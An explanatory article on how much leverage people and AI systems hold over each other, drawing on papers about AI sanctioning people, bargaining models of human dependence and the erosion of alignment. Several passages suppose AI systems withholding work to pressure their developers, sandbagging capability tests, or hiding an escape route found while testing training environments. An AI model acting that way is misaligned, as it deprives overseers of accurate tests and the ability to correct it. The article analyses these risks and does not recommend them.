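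OpenAI acknowledged that pulling its models from Cursor would hurt developers most, and they had done nothing to deserve it. Competition protected them. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Anthropic was adding computing power for Claude on Cursor. OpenAI therefore controlled something Cursor wanted but could not cut off its supply of leading models on its own. If the few companies with leading models had refused Cursor together, developers would have had a much harder time.

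### The case for and against machines that sanction people

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, ask whether machines should ever sanction people. They define sanctioning more broadly than biologists do, as any remark or action that conveys social approval or disapproval. By that definition, models already sanction people when they scold a user who wants to cheat in an exam, or refuse a request in a way that feels like a rebuke.

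The argument in favour is that people learn what is acceptable partly by being corrected. An AI teacher would have to respond when a child disrupted the class. Leibo and colleagues also worry about AI companions that mirror everything their users say. They describe a man who exchanged racist memes with a friend, at first as a joke, and apparently became radicalized within six months. A chatbot could have taken the friend's place, and its developer would have a commercial reason to let it. A companion that pointed out how such language hurts others might do some good.

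Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery give this argument some support, because critical replies made people more willing to apologize. But people also rated those replies lower, so a developer that relies on user ratings may train its models to stop offering helpful correction.

But whoever controls the models would gain influence over how everyone behaves. A government could require every chatbot to rebuke impolite speech. Leibo and colleagues find that prospect fairly dystopian for a liberal democracy, though they accept that other societies might not. They consider the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that elected governments may legitimately try to change social norms, as campaigns against smoking do, if nobody ends up worse off, but they still worry about government overreach.

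Machines may also misjudge people. A chatbot usually lacks information about who is talking to it and why. Leibo and colleagues cite research in which posts by drag queens received high toxicity scores for words that their community understood as playful. Other research they cite found that both automated systems and human moderators flag posts in African American English more often. If a model penalized people based on such scores, it would punish some groups for speaking normally.

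They argue that deciding what machines may sanction requires, at minimum, a robust governance structure. In the example of the AI teacher, the designer is also responsible for making sure that it corrects children in the right context, with the right severity and frequency. They consider a powerful party's actions legitimate when weaker parties regard those actions as appropriate. To make decisions about AI speech more legitimate, they suggest letting communities set their own standards, giving models more information about the situation, and changing standards with the culture. They also suggest that all users help shape the standards and that developers disclose the norms they have built in.

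Anthropic meets the last of these requirements fairly well, because it published the conditions under which Claude may leave. It does less well on participation, since it wrote those conditions itself and users can only send feedback afterwards. The agent that attacked Shambaugh had no such structure, and Shambaugh could not find out whom to complain to. Leibo and colleagues suggest that registering some AI systems as legal persons, as companies are, could give people something to sanction when nobody can identify the owner. But a registered agent with no assets would have nothing to lose, so its operator would still need to be liable.

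A machine may have less influence on people who know it is a machine. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe an experiment with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate. Bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but the advantage disappeared when the partners learned they were playing a bot. People may also expect a machine to cooperate while feeling less obliged to cooperate in return. A person who feels that way could easily ignore a chatbot's disapproval, unless their employer or bank had decided to act on the model's conclusions. Yasseri and colleagues note that machines acquire authority in this way, through delegation and organizational rules.

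### Doing work and being able to withhold it

An AI system that controlled something people needed could penalize them even if they didn't respect its judgment. Computing power is an obvious example, because people rely on it for several of their own sanctions.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve helps allocate computing power in Google's data centres. Language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. A machine can run out of memory while much of its processor sits idle, so AlphaEvolve wrote a short function that ranks the available machines for each job so that less capacity goes unused. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that the function had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

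This gives AlphaEvolve no power to withhold computing from anyone. It wrote the function, which now runs as ordinary code that Google's engineers can read and change. The scheduling would continue if Google switched AlphaEvolve off, and if the function failed, engineers could return to the old method and lose the 0.7%. An AI agent that approved each job as it arrived would have more of this power, particularly if Google had dismantled the alternative.

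Anthropic has reported a larger role for AI. In September 2026, the company said that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, so outsiders have reason to treat the exact figure cautiously.

Even an accurate figure would measure how much work Claude does and not what Anthropic would lose if Claude stopped. Suppose that Claude did no more of the research it now leads, and that people or older models could immediately take over half of it. If the company's projects were independent of one another, its research output would fall by

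26% × (1 − 0.5) = 13%

The loss would be greater if other projects were waiting for Claude's results, and would shrink as people took over more of the work. The Pentagon's 220 days show that replacing a model can be slow even when the model does nothing to prevent it.

To use that loss against people, Claude would have to stop working in order to change what they did, and many separate copies would have to do the same. Anthropic would notice an open refusal and could retrain the model or use an older one. But Anthropic can already withhold Claude from its customers, as OpenAI withheld its models from Cursor. So when AI takes on more valuable work, the provider usually gains leverage first.

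Quietly doing worse work would be harder to notice than refusing to work. One of the AI agents that tested OpenAI's research environments could have found an escape route and not reported it, leading the company to resume training too early. There is no evidence that any did, but the example shows why the kind of work an AI system does matters more than its share of the work. A system responsible for 1% of a company's research could have more influence over human sanctions than one responsible for 26%, if its 1% included the tests the company uses to decide which models to retrain or withdraw.

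A company could find out how much it depends on AI for such tests by having people repeat a sample of them without it. It would learn how long the tests take people and whether the AI had missed anything. METR has had trouble finding programmers willing to give up AI for a single task, so a company would probably need to do this before its staff lost the habit of doing the work themselves.

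## What happens to human leverage as AI needs people less

People can withhold chips, electricity, money and work from AI systems, but this gives them leverage only while the systems need those things. If AI came to need less from people, that leverage would weaken even if everyone judged AI work perfectly. Mohseni models this loss as a change in a bargain, and Lo and Zhao model it as a change to which AI systems spread.

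### A bargain compared with the world before AI

In Mohseni's model, people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The model treats each side as a single party with preferences, though AI's "preferences" are only shorthand for what the systems reliably do. People turn their share into well-being, and AI uses its share to pursue whatever goal it has. AI is fully productive only if people receive enough to keep supplying labour, institutions and infrastructure.

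The model compares any agreement with the pre-AI baseline and the disagreement point. The pre-AI baseline is how well off people were when they had all the resources and no AI. The disagreement point is what each side would have if cooperation broke down. Even a breakdown without war would leave people with less than they had before if AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

Bargaining guarantees people only their disagreement point, which is what they would get without a deal. Suppose that people's well-being was 100 before AI and would fall to 50 without a deal. If AI offers them 60, they do better by accepting, although they would have been better off if nobody had built it.

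Two quantities determine how much leverage people have over AI. The first is independence, the share of its productivity that AI can sustain without people. The second is the loss people can impose on AI if bargaining fails, measured as a fraction of its full output.

### When exchange alone is enough

Suppose first that AI gives people resources only to obtain their cooperation. Write θ for its independence. If AI takes everything and works alone, it produces a fraction θ of its full output. If it gives people a share x and they cooperate, it produces 1 − x. It therefore gains from the exchange only if

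x < 1 − θ

People need some minimum share, x_h, to be as well off as they were before AI. Exchange can keep them above that baseline only if

x_h < 1 − θ

The share that keeps people working must also be less than 1 − θ, but in these examples it is smaller than x_h, so x_h sets the limit. If AI triples the productivity of the resources in human hands, people need one third of them to match their old standard of living, and exchange can suffice only while independence (θ) is below two thirds. If AI makes them ten times as productive, people need one tenth, and the limit rises to nine tenths.

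The condition does not depend on how capable the AI is, because greater capability raises its gains from human cooperation and from working alone in the same proportion.

The ability to impose costs adds to what people can obtain. If they can destroy or block a fraction γ of AI's full output, the condition becomes

x_h < 1 − θ + γ

With productivity tripled, the numbers are as follows.

| Independence | Largest share AI would give in exchange | Cost people must be able to impose |
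|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 0.70 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | None |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | More than 0.23 of full output |
| 1.0 | 0 | More than 0.33 of full output |

People may find it hard to keep the threat of sanctions large enough as AI grows. If shutting down certain data centres would cut AI's output by 30% today, the same shutdown would cut it by only 3% after that output had grown tenfold. An arrangement that depends on threats alone is also not a mutualism, because AI would do better without people.

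These conditions only make a good agreement possible. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power, perhaps because it can act faster or wait longer, would give people no more than it had to. If a breakdown in bargaining would halve people's well-being, the AI could leave them with only about half, even while depending on them completely. In Mohseni's main example, where AI's independence and bargaining power rise together, exchange stops protecting people when independence is only about 0.34. Competition among AI systems for human partners would help but could not raise the human share above 1 − θ.

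Mohseni assumes, but does not claim to prove, that AI will depend less on people as it becomes more capable. That dependence would end if AI could do all human work and robots could make chips and build data centres, but it might never end if new tasks for people kept appearing.

### Why leverage belongs to whoever controls a chokepoint

AI could depend heavily on human work without any particular person benefiting. Imagine two countries that can supply the same essential part for AI chips. Each had a well-being of 60 before AI and would have 40 if it refused to supply the part. If one demands terms worth 70, the other can ask for 69 and win the contract. They undercut each other until the winner gets only 40, however badly AI needs the part. The two countries could hold out for more if they sold jointly.

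Mohseni applies this to computing power. The companies and governments that control advanced chips could keep their leverage long after other people lose theirs. In one example, the 5% of the population that controls what AI needs stays above its baseline until AI's independence from people reaches about 0.92, even if AI gives human welfare no weight. When independence is only 0.5, everyone else needs AI to give their welfare a weight of 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1.

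The example assumes that everyone else has less bargaining power than the controlling group and would lose more in a breakdown. If they matched the group on both, they would need no such concern from AI at 0.5. But the assumption is plausible for people who can easily replace one another. A person who cancels a chatbot subscription has little leverage if another customer soon signs up. Whether most people benefit from control over chips therefore depends on how the controlling group treats them.

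### Why agreements made early are worth more

Suppose people can stop AI from becoming more capable and independent. Stopping leaves people with 60 and AI with 40. Continuing would raise the total to 200, and a split of 80 for people and 120 for AI would be better for both. But once AI needs people less, it could give them only 30. If people expect this, they will stop AI's development, and both sides will lose the gains.

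This is a commitment problem, which theories of war also use to explain why a declining power may act against a rising one while it still can. A binding promise would solve it, but the promise would have to bind an AI that might later outwit whoever enforced it. People would also get worse terms if they waited, because AI would then have a stronger bargaining position. Mohseni therefore recommends creating such commitments while people can still halt the transition, but does not explain how to build one.

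Making AI somewhat more aligned, meaning that it gives human welfare more weight, does not necessarily help. Mohseni calculated how often people would wastefully halt development across many possible later combinations of independence and bargaining power. They did so in 65% of cases when AI gave their welfare no weight and in 86% when it gave a weight of 0.8, because the better-aligned AI had offered them such a good initial agreement that they had more to lose by continuing. The wasteful halts disappeared once the weight rose slightly above 0.995. These figures all depend on the example's units and settings.

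People also have to know when to halt an AI. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, even an aligned one could gain by doing badly on tests. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision on capability alone. The thresholds Amodei prefers are less prone to this problem, because a capable model could proceed once its safeguards were good enough.

### When AI can recover without people

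Lo and Zhao reach a similar result without any bargaining. In their model, an aligned AI instance uses part of its resources to serve people, while a self-directed instance uses everything to make more copies of itself. Occasionally a shared failure, such as a fault in the weights or a loss of power, hits a whole model family. People then help restore it and favour the instances that served them. Serving people therefore works like insurance, since it leaves fewer resources for copying in normal times but brings help after a failure.

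A model family that can restore itself needs less insurance. Suppose that people judge AI perfectly and offer it nothing except help after failures. Let p be the chance of a failure in each training and deployment cycle, c the share of resources that service costs, and R the family's own restoration capacity divided by people's. For a family that provides no service, starting to provide a little improves long-run growth only if

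p ÷ R > (1 − p) × c

The left side is the chance of a failure multiplied by the proportional gain in recovery. The right side is the cost in normal cycles. With p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, R must be below

0.02 ÷ (0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 0.20

Once AI can restore itself about 20% as well as people can, selection favours no service at all, even though people still provide most of the restoration capacity. The incentive is weak even below that limit. Selection favours service in 20% of an AI family's actions when the family cannot restore itself, and in about 10% when it can restore itself 10% as well as people can. Less accurate judging lowers these figures.

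The 20% limit does not apply if people also reward service in normal times. If people judge the work perfectly, full alignment is the best strategy as long as the reward at least makes up for what AI gives up by serving people, no matter how well AI can restore itself. In this example, people would have to add at least 10% to the ordinary growth of every aligned instance. This would become increasingly expensive if the AI population grew faster than the human economy.

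The 20% limit also assumes that AI acquires its ability to recover without spending resources. Lo and Zhao also consider AI families that must spend resources on it. If service takes 10% of resources and people judge with 95% accuracy, each unit of resources spent on service yields nine units of restoration. Selection favours service as long as each unit AI invests in its own recovery returns less than nine. Above nine, the best strategy switches abruptly to investment alone, and service falls to zero.

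### More AI systems, the same number of people

AI can become less dependent on people even if its recovery technology never improves. Suppose people can provide only a fixed total amount of help after each failure. If the number of AI instances grows fourfold, each can receive only a quarter as much help. If AI's own capacity to restore each instance was initially 5% of people's, it would then be 20%, roughly the point at which AI no longer has an incentive to serve people.

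Whether this dilution is permanent depends on whether AI can keep growing without human help. Lo and Zhao show that if it can, alignment eventually vanishes. If it cannot, failures repeatedly shrink the AI population, and alignment may return when each instance gets enough human help.

Dilution applies better to some kinds of help than to others. Engineers can repair only a limited number of data centres, but a software patch can fix every copy of a model. Lo and Zhao recognize this elsewhere in their paper when they assume that restoration does not become scarcer as AI spreads.

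### What happens after people stop controlling which models spread

Developers can spread aligned AI models by refusing to deploy others. If that control ends, past selection does not keep the models aligned. In Lo and Zhao's model, the types that grow fastest under the new conditions gradually take over.

Suppose that service costs 5% of resources and people no longer favour AI that provides it. Compared with a self-directed type, a fully aligned type multiplies by 0.95 in each normal cycle. After 50 cycles, its relative size is

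0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

or 8% of what it was. The model counts 50 cycles as one human generation, so each lasts about six months.

Alignment can also erode slowly enough that people miss it. In three simulations where people still gave some targeted support, average alignment stayed at 87% or higher throughout the first human generation after developers lost control. It eventually approached 48%, 38% and 20%, but took a median of 12 to 45 human generations to get close. Good behaviour soon after the loss of control would therefore be weak evidence of how AI would behave later.

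People can prevent the decline by setting up rewards that favour alignment before they give up control. If they wait, aligned types will have become rarer and will need time to recover. Lo and Zhao treat these thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody can yet estimate with much confidence the failure rate, the cost of service or AI's capacity to recover. Their model leaves out the companies that decide which systems to build.

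### When AI could sanction people instead

An AI that no longer needed people would escape some of their sanctions, but it would not necessarily be able to sanction people. To do that, it would also have to control something they needed and be able to withhold it.

| | People can manage without AI | AI controls something people need |
|---|---|---|
| AI needs people | Only people can sanction by withholding | Each side can sanction the other |
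| AI does not need people | Neither side can sanction by withholding | Only AI can sanction by withholding |

Only the bottom right corner shows a true reversal. Today's AI systems still need people, and when a customer depends on one, the provider usually controls the supply. In the bottom left corner, people would have lost leverage but could still live without AI, as long as it left them enough land, energy and materials.

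Competition for resources could hurt people without being a sanction. An AI system that outbids farmers for land harms them no matter how they behave. It would be sanctioning them only if it made their access to land depend on their behavior, as a soybean plant gives less oxygen to root nodules that supply less nitrogen.

An AI population that depends completely on people to restore it gives them some protection, even if it is badly aligned. In Lo and Zhao's model, a shrinking human population can restore fewer AI systems. Later failures then shrink the AI population, which reduces the harm and keeps human numbers from falling to zero. An AI population that can restore itself may keep growing while people decline. In one set of 1,000 simulations with self-restoration, the outcome depended on when failures happened, because early failures slowed AI's growth and gave people more time to expand.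 People secured lasting growth within ten human generations in 52% of the runs.

### How people could lose leverage gradually

People could lose leverage even if no AI system seizes power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on human work. Labour receives about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People earn money by working for companies and influence companies by choosing what to buy.

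If AI replaced most human workers, strikes would have less effect because employers could use AI instead. People would also lose wages and, with less to spend, much of their power as customers, so boycotts would have less effect too. Companies that closely supervised AI might lose to rivals that let it make decisions. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop learning skills they think AI will soon take over, which would make the change harder to reverse. A government that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to represent its citizens.

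People might not notice at first that they are losing leverage, because they could be getting richer. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment: people keep considerable wealth but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford necessities, perhaps because AI has driven up the price of land and energy. This is more dangerous, but it becomes a sanction only if AI systems can grant or refuse those necessities according to how people act.

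The figures for wages and spending show how much the economy depends on people now, but they are not evidence that it is becoming less dependent. Labour's share has stayed near 60% for more than a century, through many waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved into more complex ones, whereas AI could compete for nearly all mental work.

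*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress. OpenAI and Anthropic did briefly pause or postpone training in 2026, which shows that companies can still stop. But it is little evidence that they could hold back for years while competing with one another.

### Would comparative advantage keep people employed?

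Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, published in Noahpinion, explains why people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI did every task better. Suppose some amount of computing power could produce $1,000 of value by treating a patient or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering, while a human doctor would produce only $200 by treating the same patient. Using the computing power to treat the patient would mean giving up the more valuable engineering work, so it makes sense to leave the patient to the doctor. Economists call this comparative advantage. Cheaper computing would not remove the effect, because the supply would still be limited and someone would have to choose how to use it.

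Smith says this outcome is possible but not guaranteed. It depends on a limit that restricts AI but not people, such as a shortage of chips. If companies could turn energy directly into more computing power, AI would compete with people for energy, and AI owners might bid up the price until people could not afford food. Smith thinks governments would probably prevent that, and he supports limits on how much land and energy data centres can use. His hopeful case may therefore depend on people keeping some control over computing power.

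Mohseni accepts that comparative advantage can give people useful work, but argues that it doesn't guarantee a minimum wage. In the example where AI triples human productivity, people need a third of all resources to match their former standard of living. If their work adds only 5% to AI's full output, a self-interested AI would give them at most that 5%, and less if they had to compete with each other for the work. *On comparative advantage and AGI* also argues that the principle doesn't guarantee enough jobs for everyone who wants one or wages above any particular level.

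### Would AI leave people alone or respect their rights?

AI might have little reason to harm people if it could meet its own goals without taking what they have. Mohseni attributes a version of this argument to Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) and agrees that people who care only about consumption would take little to satisfy. If AI took nothing from them, a breakdown in cooperation would only return them to their pre-AI baseline.

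The disagreement is about whether an AI's goal could always use more resources. If it could, the AI would lose something by leaving even a small amount to people, and the more capable it became, the more weight it would have to give human welfare to leave them enough. If its goal had a limit, the required weight could be much lower. In one set of Mohseni's calculations, where AI had high independence and strong bargaining power, the median required weight was 0.98 when the value of its goal grew with capability and 0.51 when it did not. The more pessimistic result depends on the first kind of goal, and nobody knows which kind future systems will have. If people also value being able to correct AI, they need it to care somewhat about them even when its goal is limited, because correction can stop it from achieving that goal.

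Legal rights might give AI a reason to cooperate. Barnett proposes giving AI systems legal freedoms so that they can pursue their goals openly and have less reason to deceive people. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that rights to own property and make contracts would let people and AI trade repeatedly to their mutual benefit. A system that expected to keep trading would have a reason not to cheat.

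According to Mohseni, Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans". The prospect of future trade would be weakest for these systems. Courts could still protect people by penalizing AI systems that took their property. AI systems might be reluctant to undermine those courts if they needed them to settle disputes with one another. But in the example above, if AI were fully independent, the penalty would have to exceed a third of its output. If the enforcers were AI systems, people would depend on those systems' willingness to protect them.

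Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, is more hopeful about institutions. In the paper's simulations, people and AI reach a stable, mutually beneficial relationship under suitable governance. Too little or too much governance can reduce the benefits or let one side dominate. These results give a reason to want good institutions. But because the model builds in governance as a stabilizing force, it doesn't show that people could maintain those institutions after AI stopped needing their cooperation.

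### Mitochondria and horses

Some very unequal biological partnerships have lasted. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside the cells of animals, plants and fungi, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Their survival inside far larger cells suggests that a weaker partner does not have to disappear.

Mohseni replies that the host still needs the energy mitochondria supply. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do their essential work. After tractors and motor vehicles took over much of the work horses did, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half.

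The host also gained control over mitochondria as most of their genes moved into its nucleus. Domesticated animals have likewise survived under a stronger partner's control, and many receive food and protection. If people survived alongside AI in the same way, AI would control the conditions under which they lived and had children. They might live comfortably, but in the position that Boudry and Friederich now assign to AI.
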